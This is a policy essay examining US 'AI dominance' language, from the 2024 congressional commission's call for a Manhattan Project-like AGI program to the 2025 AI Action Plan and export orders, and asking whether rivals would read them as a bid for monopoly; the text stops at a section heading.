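# US AI dominance language, from the 2024 congressional commission to the Genesis Mission, and whether rivals would read it as a bid for monopoly

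## What the documents are and what would count as a bid for monopoly

Since November 2024, official bodies in the United States have described artificial intelligence (AI) as a race that the country has to win, with China as the main opponent. They have twice compared the effort they want to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. They may want the country to stay ahead of its rivals, as states generally do in technologies that matter to them, or they may want it to be the only one with decisive AI and to stop all others from matching it. Other governments have reason to care which it is, since some strategists expect rivals to sabotage any state that tries to get sole possession.

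Most of the language comes from three documents. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* is a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AI as capable as people. In *America's AI Action Plan*, published in July 2025, the White House wrote that America is in a race for "global dominance" in AI. In November 2025, President Donald Trump signed *Launching the Genesis Mission*, an executive order directing the Department of Energy to build a shared AI platform for scientific research.

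| Date | Document | Author | Addressee | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November 2024 | Annual report, with 32 recommendations | U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Congress | None; Congress may act on it or not |
| July 2025 | *America's AI Action Plan* | White House | Federal agencies and the public | None of its own; a statement of the administration's policy |
| 24 November 2025 | Executive Order 14363, in the Federal Register | President Trump | Federal agencies, chiefly the Department of Energy | Binds agencies, within existing law and existing money |

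### Who can bind whom

Congress created the commission in October 2000 to study what trade and economic ties with China mean for national security. Its twelve members approved the 2024 report unanimously and sent it to the Speaker of the House and the president pro tempore of the Senate. They advise Congress and do not speak for the president, who in November 2024 was still Joe Biden. Their recommendations do not authorize spending or bind officials unless Congress passes a law.

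A White House plan is closer to power, but it isn't law either. Richards (2021), in *Executive Orders*, a legal guide for members of Congress, explains that any presidential directive has legal effect only if it rests on the president's powers under Article II of the Constitution or on power that Congress has delegated. A list of things the administration wants done does not by itself draw on either, so officials who act on an item in the plan, such as stricter enforcement of chip export controls, must find their authority elsewhere. The plan still matters because the people who would carry it out answer to the president, and a foreign government trying to work out American intentions may well learn more from it than from a regulation.

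An executive order is a written directive from the president. It has the force of law if he has the power to issue it. A later president can generally revoke it, Richards notes, and Congress can nullify an order that rests on power Congress delegated. The Genesis order, as published in the Federal Register, ends with the standard limits that agencies carry it out "subject to the availability of appropriations" and that it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court.

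An appropriation is a law in which Congress permits spending from a given source of public money and sets the amount, period and purpose. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Roles in Spending* (2025) states that no power of the president, even one that comes from the Constitution, can take money out of the Treasury without an appropriation. Congress often votes one sum for a range of activities and lets the agency choose among them, so a president can steer some general research money towards AI, but he cannot increase the total. A presidential order can therefore rearrange an existing effort, but something the size of the Manhattan Project would take an act of Congress, or a way round Congress.

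### What the Manhattan Project was

The Manhattan Project ran from 1942 to 1946 under the Army Corps of Engineers, with one goal, a nuclear bomb, and one customer, the government. It cost about $2.2 billion, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), and in its peak year it took 1% of federal spending and 0.4% of gross domestic product. Alex Wellerstein's *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (2013) puts peak employment at around 125,000 people, in June 1944, the vast majority of whom did not know what the work was for. Most of the effort was construction, and around 80% of the money went to the plants at Hanford and Oak Ridge, which made the plutonium and enriched uranium. The research laboratory at Los Alamos took 4%. To save time, the managers spent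 hundreds of millions of dollars on unproven processes, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Vannevar Bush, the scientist who administered the early work, warned President Franklin Roosevelt that defending the budget before an appropriations committee would ruin the project's secrecy, so the first money came from funds at the president's discretion. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check, though Congress still knew almost nothing about the project.

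Someone who invokes the Manhattan Project may mean very little of this. Wellerstein found people calling for new Manhattan Projects for cancer, solar power and even nutritional supplements, where the phrase conveys a lot of public money and a sense of hurry. Epoch AI's *How big could an AI Manhattan Project get* takes the 0.4% of GDP as its starting point for a hypothetical national AI effort, which comes to about $120 billion a year in an economy of roughly $30 trillion. But the comparison can also imply central command, a weapon as the product, and the conviction that an enemy will get there first if we don't. It fits worst on secrecy, because the project's own security officers would have silenced anyone who publicly called for an atomic bomb in 1942, so a published call for a Manhattan Project already departs from the original.

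The project also shows that a programme's original purpose can be a poor guide to its outcome. It began out of fear of a German bomb, and its founders saw an American one as a deterrent. Officials later came to assume that the United States would use the bomb whether or not the enemy had one, and in 1945 the country became the world's only nuclear power. Its monopoly lasted four years. Soviet spies had penetrated the project deeply, and Wellerstein lists the long-term viability of an American nuclear monopoly among the "deeply incorrect assumptions" behind postwar policy.

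### AGI, superintelligence and the military stakes

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has no agreed definition. Most contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, use the term for a system that performs a general range of valuable tasks at or above human level, with some autonomy. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission uses a stricter definition, under which AGI systems are "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" and would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. These two criteria are not quite consistent, because a system could match people in every domain without beating the best person at everything. A system that did beat the best person at everything would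 be well on the way to superintelligence, which *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The distinction between AGI and superintelligence matters because the argument that sole possession would be decisive depends mostly on superintelligence.

That argument starts from research speed. A superintelligence would accelerate all later military innovation, whereas a bomb is a single invention. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed, all working on their successors. If this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year. A state that started slightly ahead could pull away from its rivals and keep its advantage for years, perhaps indefinitely. If that is right, an ordinary lead can become a monopoly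 without anyone having planned one.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe two levels of power the winner could gain. With "subnuclear dominance", a state could overpower its adversaries even though their nuclear deterrents still worked, for instance through a sudden cyberattack that destroyed their critical infrastructure. With a "strategic monopoly", it could also defeat those deterrents, because AI had located hidden submarines and mobile launchers or made an effective missile shield possible. Rivals' survival would then depend on that state's choices. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, testimony to a Senate subcommittee, Mitre (2025) also described a possible cyber "wonder weapon", so good at finding holes in an enemy's defenses that one strike would leave the victim unable to respond in kind.

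James Fearon, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, does not believe that AGI would let a country disarm a nuclear rival. He argues that a first strike against a well-protected arsenal requires an enormous number of things to go right at once, with no realistic rehearsal, and that a more intelligent attacker would still lack the information it needs. The defender also has cheap countermeasures. It can cut its command systems off from outside networks, choose its weapons' routes at random, build decoys, or smuggle a nuclear device into the attacker's country if missiles stop working. Fearon's example is North Korea, whose nuclear weapons make an invasion almost unthinkable even though its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States. On this view, the first country to reach AGI would not gain enough military power to justify panic.

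This seems persuasive for states whose arsenals could survive an attack, the condition Fearon himself sets. It is less reassuring for states without nuclear weapons. It also doesn't settle how governments will behave, because leaders act on what they believe a technology can do, as Karl Mueller argues in the same collection. A rival that wrongly expects a disarming strike may still act to prevent it.

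Other sceptics doubt that a monopoly would last. A commentary from the Lowy Institute points out that Chinese laboratories follow the American ones closely, so others would soon catch up with the first to reach superintelligence unless its advantage were decisive at once. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* argues that a permanent lead requires a breakthrough one can defend, and there may be none. Mitre adds that in military history the ability to adopt a technology has mattered more than inventing it first.

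### Lead, dominance, monopoly

A lead means being ahead of rivals who can still catch up. A monopoly bid is an attempt by one state both to obtain decisive AI capability alone and to keep rivals from matching it. Being first is not enough to count as a bid, even though the first state to obtain the capability will be the only one with it for a while.

The documents use "dominance" often but do not define it, which makes it hard to interpret. In the Genesis order, Trump wrote of a race for "global technology dominance" and also of securing "energy dominance", which presumably does not mean that other countries should go without energy. The commission accused China of pursuing "global dominance" in sectors including batteries and robotics, by which it meant exports and other countries' dependence. But Hendrycks and colleagues use the same word for one state's complete control over the rest.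 Because the meaning varies, a reader who assumes from the start that dominance means monopoly is assuming the answer rather than drawing it from the evidence.

"Winning" has a similar problem. According to *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026), the administration misleadingly treats AI as a contest with one finish line and one victor. If there is no finish line, winning may mean only staying ahead of competitors who remain in the race.

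### Four questions for judging a move

A speech, an order and an export rule are different sorts of evidence, but the same four questions apply to each.

1. Does it seek exclusive possession, or only a lead? One rough test is to imagine a rival reaching the same capability a year later. If the people behind the move would still call it a success, they wanted a lead. Exports to allies do not settle the matter, since a country can sell access to a system and keep the system itself.

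2. Is its object AGI, or something narrower? A state with the only good AI model for fusion experiments would own something valuable, and no rival would be at its mercy. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five AI races between the United States and China, among them the race to bring AI into the economy and the race to shape the global AI ecosystem. A country could come out ahead in either without holding a decisive capability alone.

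3. Does it bring authority, money, computing power and secrecy? The Manhattan Project had the wartime equivalents of all of these. Authority means a statute or a valid order, and money ordinarily means an appropriation. Computing power means chips and data centres, and here the government has a tool in the "DX rating", the highest US defense priority for orders, which suppliers must fill before others. The money test is weaker than it would have been in 1942, though. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that large corporations are already paying for projects that aim at superintelligence, so a government might get a long way by directing private capacity. And a well-kept secret leaves no trace in published documents, which makes its absence from them poor evidence that nothing is going on.

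4. Does it stop rivals from catching up? Denial covers any measure that keeps a rival from the chips, computing access or knowledge it would need. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, describes a belief in Washington that the only rational course is maximum acceleration together with maximum denial. The degree matters, and so does the intended duration: controls that cost a rival a year protect a lead, while a monopoly needs controls that hold. Denial by a state with no AGI effort in its own territory, public or private, would produce no monopoly at all. An effort without denial would produce a head start, unless AI research speeds itself up fast enough to make the head start permanent.

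## The commission's 2024 call for a Manhattan Project-like AGI program

On 19 November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) asked Congress to set up and fund a program "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission modeled the proposal on the Manhattan Project, which made the United States the only country with an atomic bomb for four years.

The call is also very short. After defining AGI, the commission made two requests. It asked Congress to give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, along with the associated funding, at a pace that fits "the goal of U.S. AGI leadership". It also asked Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give items in the AI ecosystem a "DX Rating", so that the project would have national priority. The commission didn't name a budget, a deadline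 or an agency to run the program, and Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* notes that there was no specific funding plan. The commission also didn't discuss secrecy or who would own the resulting system.

Some press coverage words the definition of AGI differently. MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, quoted the commission as writing that AGI would "usurp" the sharpest human minds at every task. The executive summary and USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a working paper that cites the 2024 definition, both use "surpass". The commission may have corrected an early text. It now uses "surpass", which also makes more sense as a government goal, since "usurp" implies taking people's place.

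### First of ten

MeriTalk also called the AGI program the commission's top recommendation. It comes first among ten "key" recommendations, out of 32 in all, but the commissioners wrote in their covering letter only that they considered these ten the most important, not that they had ranked them. The numbering doesn't simply follow the chapters. On the commission's web page, USCC's *Recommendations*, the first five key recommendations of 2025 come from chapters 3, 6, 9, 6 and 10, so somebody evidently chose the order. But the defense of Taiwan came tenth that year, and the commissioners can hardly have thought it the least important of the ten. First place probably means little more than that the commission wanted people to notice the AGI program.

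All twelve members voted for the report as a whole, which also dealt with duty-free parcels, biotechnology and tax breaks for investors in Chinese companies, so a member could have supported it without caring much about AGI. Still, the letter records a "broad and bipartisan consensus" on the contents. The text was current to 11 October 2024, before the election that returned Trump to office, so the idea predates his second administration.

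### How a DX rating would work

The DX rating is the higher of two ratings in the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of federal rules under the Defense Production Act of 1950 that gives defense orders priority. Most defense contracts carry the lower rating, DO, which takes precedence over commercial orders. DX orders take precedence over both, and the Pentagon reserves the rating for a small number of programs it considers most urgent.

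Suppose a cloud company has a contract under the AGI program and needs 50,000 AI chips by June. The chip designer has already promised its output for the year to commercial customers.

1. The cloud company sends an order that carries the DX rating, a delivery date and a signed statement that this is a rated order for national defense.
2. The chip designer generally has to accept, on the same prices and terms that it gives other buyers. If it really can't deliver by June, it must offer the earliest date it can manage. Earlier promises to commercial customers are not an excuse.
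3. It rearranges its schedule. A social media company that was expecting chips in May may now get them in September, and an ordinary DO-rated military order may have to wait as well.
4. The designer puts the same rating on its own orders for the memory, packaging and circuit boards that it needs for these chips. Its suppliers then have to do the same rearranging, and so do theirs.

The cloud company still pays for everything. A rating moves an order forward in the queue but doesn't increase the supply of chips, so the program gets its chips sooner only by delaying other customers' orders.

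A DX rating would work less well for AI than for products such as missiles. Most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, where American law does not bind the factories. A chip designer could have to hand over chips from its existing allocation, but it could not force the factory to make more. The commission's wording is also very broad. DX ratings normally go to particular programs, whereas "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" could include chips, memory, cooling equipment and the transformers that connect a data centre to the grid. If most of the industry's orders had the highest rating, few would benefit much from it, and other urgent defense programs would have to compete with all of them.

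A DX rating would affect a rival indirectly. It doesn't forbid exports, but a Chinese company licensed to buy American chips would have to wait behind the program, like any other commercial customer.

### Contracts and laboratories

Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who proposed the program, told Axios in February 2025 that it "has to be contract vehicles with AI companies", and that the commission had left the details to the executive branch. He added that the Apollo program and the Manhattan Project were also contracts with industry.

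The contracts would need multiyear authority because Congress usually funds agencies one year at a time, and an agency cannot promise a company more than Congress has voted. With that authority, an agency could commit to buying several years of computing and model development, typically with a payment to the company if the government cancels early. The company could borrow against that commitment to start on data centres that take years to build. The commission presumably preferred contracts because a new government laboratory would first have to hire researchers away from the companies and find its own computing power.

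Who ends up with the result matters more to the question of monopoly. Kuiken's comparison is only partly right on this point. Companies did build and run much of the Manhattan Project, but the government owned the plants and nobody else could buy the product. An AI company under contract keeps its staff, its other customers and, unless the contract provides otherwise, much of what it develops. It might sell nearly the same model to a bank or an allied government. A government that wanted sole possession would need clauses on ownership, security and exclusivity, and the commission proposed none. It could be that the commission didn't want exclusivity, or equally that it left the matter to the executive branch, as it did all the other details.

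### Racing to be first, or to be alone

Kuiken's remarks are mostly consistent with seeking a lead rather than a monopoly. He told Axios that it was critical for the United States to be "the first mover". Asked about the danger of losing control of AGI, he said there were risks along the way, but that he would rather the American government have this capability than the Chinese government. A rough test is whether the program would still have succeeded if China had reached AGI a year after the United States. As written, it would have, because its goal was to race to AGI and acquire it.

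The trouble comes from another of the ten key recommendations, on export controls. It asked the president to set up a task force, reporting to the national security advisor, on "limiting China's access to and development of" advanced technologies that threaten national security. Limiting access could just mean keeping American products from China, but limiting development is a larger aim because it extends to what Chinese engineers do with their own resources.

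The commission did not connect the two recommendations, and it never wrote that China must not have AGI. The word "limiting" also doesn't specify how much or for how long. But a Chinese official who read the recommendations side by side would find both parts of a monopoly bid, acquiring a technology and denying it to a rival, in a list that the same twelve people had approved. The official could reasonably wonder whether the two belonged together, but would be wrong to treat them as a US government decision, because the commission can only advise.

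### Was China racing?

Jacob Helberg, another commissioner, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI and that Americans had to take this extremely seriously. According to Digital Watch's summary, he also warned that Chinese advances could shift the global balance of power.

There was little public evidence that China was racing to build AGI. The commission held six hearings in 2024, one of them on current and emerging technologies, and heard 59 witnesses. It concluded that the United States and China were "neck and neck" in critical technologies overall, with the lead varying by technology, as quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. It put the United States ahead in AI models, while China had numerous state-led and seemingly private efforts to build advanced ones. None of these findings is about AGI, which comes up only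 a handful of times in the almost 800-page report, always where the commission recommends that the United States build it. There is plenty of evidence that China has wanted to lead the world in AI since at least 2017, but a country can want that without trying to build a system that outperforms people at everything.

The commission also made factual slips that a specialist would have caught, such as referring to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. The commission may still have been right about what AGI would mean, but these slips make it harder to assume that expert analysis lay behind its recommendation.

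Later accounts of Chinese policy suggest that Beijing is not racing to AGI. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) contrasts Washington, where people sometimes talk of a "race to AGI", with Beijing, where the discussion is less abstract and focuses on economic and industrial uses. As part of their industrial policy, Chinese leaders want AI to be a $100 billion industry by 2030 and to add more than $1 trillion of value in other industries, such as health care, manufacturing and robotics. Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, told a House committee that achieving AGI is not the goal of Chinese policymakers, who want to use AI as a general-purpose technology. Even the commission's own working paper, *Two Loops*, distinguishes AGI from "general AI", a Chinese term for systems with broad capabilities, and links the Chinese term to aims like raising factory productivity.

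This evidence is limited because all of it postdates the recommendation, and it concerns the aims of policymakers, which individual Chinese laboratories need not share. It also wouldn't show a secret program. The commissioners received classified briefings, and they put some of what they learn from such briefings into classified annexes, so they may have known things they could not publish.

Kuiken's account, however, makes it seem less likely that the proposal rested on secret proof of a Chinese AGI program. He told Axios that when he proposed the US program, he urged his colleagues to assume that China could surprise them at any time, and not to wait for the intelligence community to tell them that China was further ahead than they had thought. He would not have needed this argument if he had such proof.

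The argument has some merit as a case for precaution. An AGI program would take years to organise, and if coming second were irreversible, proof might arrive too late to be useful. The founders of the Manhattan Project acted on a similar fear of a German bomb. Shortly before the interview, the Chinese company DeepSeek had released a model that came close to the best American ones, the kind of surprise Kuiken had in mind. Randall Schriver, then the commission's vice chair, told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" as the new administration considered tighter export controls. The model was evidence of what Chinese engineers could do, but it gave little indication of whether their government had decided to race for AGI.

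The argument doesn't depend on evidence about a rival's intentions, so a rival can use it just as well, which should worry other people more than it worries strategists who favor copying their rivals.

 

An official in Beijing who reasoned as Kuiken did would assume that the United States was racing to build AGI, and could cite the commission's recommendation as evidence. American politicians made a similar mistake in the late 1950s, when they warned of a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that turned out to be in America's favour. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose an AGI Manhattan Project partly because they expect it to provoke rivals.

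### The reports of 2025 and 2026

USCC's *2025 Report to Congress* (2025), which the commission again approved unanimously, does not include an AGI program among its nine public key recommendations. The tenth, on "U.S.-China advanced technology competition", is classified, so readers without access to the annex can't tell whether it concerns AGI. Four of the twelve members had changed by then. Helberg had left, but Kuiken remained.

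The closest successor to the AGI proposal is the commission's call for a national goal of "Quantum First" by 2030. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to solve certain problems that ordinary computers cannot, and a powerful enough one could break much of the encryption that protects the internet. The commission asked for significant funding, new laboratories, a software institute and training for more specialists, with a focus on codebreaking, drug discovery and materials. This plan is much more concrete than the AGI proposal, which had no date or list of uses.

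The commission wrote that it "presumes" China is racing to build a codebreaking quantum computer and is probably concealing its most advanced work. It added that the first to succeed could gain an irreversible strategic advantage. Kuiken's advice not to wait for intelligence had, in effect, become the stated basis of a recommendation. Presuming concealment makes the claim that China is racing very hard to refute, since a lack of visible progress is then what one would expect. The commission also wrote that whoever leads in quantum technology and AI will gain a "likely persistent advantage" in intelligence and targeting. This is still the language of leadership, but a persistent lead is harder to distinguish from a monopoly than a temporary one.

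On chips, the 2025 commission was stricter in some ways and looser in others. It wanted officials to refuse outright the export licences that they had until then presumed they would refuse. For advanced chips not already barred from export, it proposed that foreign customers rent them through the cloud instead of buying them. Chinese companies could have rented computing power too, as long as the cloud provider checked who they were and reported suspected military use or espionage. A government bent on keeping AGI to itself would hardly let its rival rent the means to build it, unless it was confident that it could cut off access in time. Access to rented chips can be cut off, unlike access to chips that have been sold.

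By 2026 the commission had shifted its focus towards data and the use of AI in industry. In *Two Loops* it argued that cheap Chinese models spread through factories and logistics networks, where they generate data that developers use to improve the next models. Chip controls do little to prevent this because they mainly affect the training of the most advanced systems. On this account, China could gain ground without winning a race to AGI, and an American AGI program might not stop it.

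The commission followed this with a report on Chinese data policy in August. *US advisory body says China’s data dominance gives it AI advantage* (Chen, 2026) reports that China is turning data into a national asset to power its AI goals. The Chinese news site Guancha (观察者网) gave more of the argument in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026): American companies have nearly used up the open internet as training material, while China is collecting data from businesses and machines that isn't available on the web. Kuiken, by then the vice chair, called a national data strategy the commission's most important recommendation. He may have meant only the most important in that report, but the choice is striking because he had proposed the AGI program.

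USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has one chapter on data and another on China's bid to control AI "from Wafer to Weights". It came with 30 recommendations, ten of them key, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026), a summary in Chinese. Those on technology include:

- independent security reviews and time-limited authorisation for Chinese open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) in sensitive uses such as critical infrastructure
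- an "American data initiative" to coordinate how the federal government manages its data
- a rule that companies exporting advanced AI chips to China must certify that the sales don't take manufacturing capacity that the United States needs.

Radio Free Asia's summary of the 30 recommendations mentions no AGI program. This is weak evidence that the commission has dropped the idea, because a news summary leaves a lot out, though it would be odd for a journalist to omit a renewed call for a Manhattan Project. The rule on chip exports keeps part of the thinking behind the DX rating, since both concern who gets scarce chips first. But a DX rating would push back every other customer, at home and abroad, while the certificate applies only to sales to China. The commission also found that China remained well behind in computing power, mainly because of American export controls, according to UA.News'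 *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026). If so, the controls were working to some extent without an AGI program.

### What Congress did

Congress does not appear to have created or funded the program. When Kuiken and Schriver spoke to Axios in early 2025, Congress was busy with a large budget bill, and the commissioners were still presenting their report to lawmakers and officials. The closest thing in law is probably a provision of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, the annual defense policy bill, that requires the Pentagon to form a steering committee on the future of AI. The committee's work includes studying technologies that could lead to AGI. It may one day recommend a program, but it has no mandate to acquire AGI.

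The commission's next key recommendation in 2024 was to end the exemption that lets packages worth less than $800 enter the country duty free, and in July 2025 Congress voted to repeal that exemption from 2027. The commission may not have caused the repeal, since many others wanted it too. But lawmakers were able to act on a proposal from the same page when they had their own reasons to, so neglect of the commission does not fully explain why they did not act on the AGI program. They apparently had no strong enough reason of their own to pursue it. Many may have seen no need for the government to pay, since private companies were already spending enormous sums on advanced AI.

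By late 2026 the debate in Congress had moved a long way from the commission's proposal. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) put "Build the American Alternative" first among its groups of recommendations on Chinese AI, meaning American models that would compete for customers with cheap Chinese open-weight ones. Democrats won majorities in both houses in the November elections, and Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey, predicts bills on data centres, the safety of the most advanced models and workers' welfare. Some bipartisan proposals would ban superintelligence, which would be hard to reconcile with a race to build systems that surpass the sharpest human minds at every task.

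Chip exports are the exception to this loss of interest in the race. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) describes a push from both parties for stricter controls in the year-end defense bill. Congress has shown much more interest in denying China advanced chips than in funding an AGI program. That might not reassure a rival, because American companies are pursuing more capable AI with or without a federal program, and tighter controls would slow rivals trying to catch up.

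## Dominance as stated policy since January 2025

Congress did not establish the commission's proposed AGI program, but on 23 January 2025, three days into his second term, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". His officials have since used the word "dominance" for purposes as different as exporting chips, removing state laws and equipping soldiers, which is one reason it is hard to say what they mean by it.

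### From leadership to dominance

Trump took half of that sentence from Executive Order 13859, which he signed in February 2019, during his first term. It committed the government to "sustain and enhance" the country's scientific, technological and economic "leadership position" in AI. The later order kept the verbs but replaced "leadership position" with "dominance". Most of the 2019 order concerned research, government data, technical standards and training, but Trump also told agencies to open foreign markets to American AI companies and to keep critical AI technology away from strategic competitors.

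Biden kept the word "leadership" and attached conditions to it. In his national security memorandum of October 2024, he wanted the United States to lead the world in "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI and to help build international rules for it. He also warned that the country could lose ground to strategic competitors if it moved too slowly, and he made tracking foreign operations against American AI companies a top priority for the intelligence agencies. Both parties shared the wish to stay ahead and to stop China from taking American technology, and that wish predated the talk of dominance.

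The new word "dominance" may not have meant much to the drafters of the 2025 order. *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (White House, 2025) keeps "leadership" in its title, and its purpose clause is about solidifying America's position as "the global leader in AI". The order uses "dominance" only in its policy statement, which the Benton Institute's summary of the same title reproduces, and treats it as a means to human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. A country could have all three without being the only one with advanced AI.

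The word "sustain" also implies that Trump thought America already dominated AI in January 2025. America had no monopoly then, and DeepSeek had released its reasoning model, R1, earlier the same week. "Dominance" as he used it was therefore compatible with having strong rivals. However, "enhance" leaves room for wanting more, and Trump set no upper limit.

The instructions that came with the new policy were mostly about American regulation. Trump had already revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day in office. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* reports that in the January order he told senior officials to end the Biden administration's measures to regulate advanced models. He also gave his advisers 180 days to write an action plan.

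### What is in the action plan

The advisers published *America's AI Action Plan* on 23 July 2025. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, signed the introduction with David Sacks, the adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, and Marco Rubio, the national security adviser. Trump wrote in a preface that achieving and maintaining "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" was a national security imperative.

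Stronger wording would be hard to find in an official document on AI. Taken literally, "unchallenged" rules out having a close rival. A monopoly would fit that description, but so would a lead so large that nobody tried to close it. However, Trump was writing about technology in general, and he did not explain in the preface how to keep challengers away.

The introduction is more specific about what the winner gets. Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio wrote that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", and that economic and military benefits would follow. An ecosystem here includes chips, data centres, models, applications and, in effect, everyone who uses them. They left the reasoning mostly implicit, but presumably a hospital that buys American chips will tend to run software written for those chips, and its programmers will learn American tools. Other developers then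 write for the tools that have the most users. When engineers later meet to agree on a technical standard, they are more likely to choose what is already in common use. A larger ecosystem helps at every step, but no step requires competitors to have nothing to sell.

The three men also compared AI with the space race, which America won. After losing the race to the moon, the Soviet Union kept its rockets and ran space stations for years. The Manhattan Project would have been the natural comparison for a monopoly, but the plan doesn't mention it.

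The action plan's wording is inconsistent. In its first sentence, America is in a race to "achieve" dominance, but a few lines later it has to "retain" it. In the summary on the White House's AI website, *President Trump's AI Strategy and Action Plan*, the military benefits become "security" benefits, and the nation wins by itself rather than with its allies, as in the full text. Somebody probably made these changes just to shorten the text, but a foreign analyst comparing the two versions would struggle to tell whether the policy had softened or hardened. The website still had this wording after June 2026.

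The plan's three pillars are accelerating innovation, building infrastructure, and leading in international diplomacy and security. They are convenient for dividing work among agencies, but the third groups exports to allies with restrictions on adversaries. Sorting the recommended actions by how they would affect a rival is more useful here.

| Function | Examples from the plan | Effect on a rival |
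|---|---|---|
| Building at home | Faster permits and federal land for data centres, more power stations, chip factories, training for electricians | Indirect: the United States moves faster |
| Supplying allies | Packages of American chips, models, applications and standards | Fewer foreign customers |
| Releasing open models | Cheaper computing for start-ups and academics, help for small firms that adopt open models | Some help: anyone can download the models |
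| Restricting rivals | Location checks on chips, controls on parts for chipmaking machines, pressure on allies to match American controls | Harder to catch up |
| Managing risks | Tests of advanced models for cyber and weapons dangers, research into how models work, screening of DNA orders | Little, apart from more spying on foreign AI projects |

The plan devotes far more space to building at home than to anything else. The White House wanted agencies to exempt many data centres from lengthy environmental reviews, to keep old power stations running, and to consider a state's AI rules before sending it money. The same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14318 on data centre permits, which also revoked Biden's order on AI infrastructure, according to the notes in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. · Chapter 119*. The government would probably want many of these measures even if China had no AI industry.

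Trump signed Executive Order 14320 to promote AI exports. Under the order, groups of companies propose a complete package, from the hardware up to the applications, which the plan calls the "full AI technology stack". The Department of Commerce selects the groups. Other agencies, including the Export-Import Bank and the State Department, then help arrange deals with foreign buyers, provided the deals meet American security requirements. A government that wants AI for its hospitals could get its chips, model and software from one American group, perhaps with an American loan. George Mason University's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack, Executive Order 14320* (2025) reproduces the purpose clause, in which Trump wrote that worldwide adoption would secure America's "continued technological dominance". This is the closest he has come to explaining the word, and it implies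 that a country gains dominance by having others use its products.

The plan's support for open-weight models fits the same idea. It credits them with "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards in business and research, but a laboratory in Beijing can use them too. The White House left developers to decide whether to release their models, so companies may well publish their second-best systems and keep the best. Even so, encouraging open release would work against an attempt to gain sole possession of advanced AI.

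The restrictive part is shorter but blunter. Kratsios and his colleagues described denying foreign adversaries access to advanced computing as a matter of "geostrategic competition and national security". They also wanted allies to adopt American controls and not sell China anything that American companies are barred from selling it. If persuasion failed, they wanted the United States to use tariffs and its rules on foreign products made with American technology. This makes the offer to allies less purely commercial than it looks. Countries can buy the American stack if they join "America's AI alliance", and joining seems to involve helping to deny adversaries access to advanced computing.

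### What the plan leaves out

The action plan does not use the terms AGI or superintelligence, and it does not propose that the government build a frontier model, one at the limit of what is currently possible. The White House expected companies to build those models. It wanted America to have "the most powerful AI systems in the world", which implies that other countries will have less powerful ones.

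A search for "monopoly" turns up only one near match, in the passage on chipmaking, where the White House wrote that America and its close allies hold "near-monopolies" on many critical components and processes. The sentence describes the present and is about the machines and parts that factories need to make chips. It still matters because a country that controls what its rival needs to make chips may be able to hold the rival back in AI without ever announcing that as its goal.

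The word "dominance" occurs six times with reference to AI or technology, only in introductory passages and never in a recommended action. So no official has the task of achieving it, and agencies have no measure of progress toward it. The recommended actions use more modest verbs, such as "evaluate", "explore" and "convene".

Several of the plan's proposals would still be useful to a secret national program. The White House wanted data centres for the military and intelligence agencies that could withstand attacks by the most capable states, and it wanted to help AI companies guard against spies and disloyal staff. It also wanted the Pentagon to make agreements with cloud companies for priority access to computing power in a national emergency. This resembles the DX rating the commission had proposed, but the commission wanted priority in peacetime to develop AGI, while the plan is meant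 to ensure enough computing power during a war.

Two passages suggest that the White House wasn't thinking about sole possession. In one, it identified the main bottleneck as slow adoption, particularly in large organisations and in fields like health care, where distrust and complicated rules get in the way. That emphasis suggests it didn't expect one decisive system to settle everything. In the other, it justified testing American models for dangers on the grounds that they are "a preview for what foreign adversaries will possess" in the near future. So it was planning for rivals to match today's models soon. It could still hope to be further ahead by then, but it apparently didn't expect its restrictions to hold them back permanently.

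The missing terms are weaker evidence than these passages, since the White House could have left AGI to the companies without mentioning it.

### A share of the market

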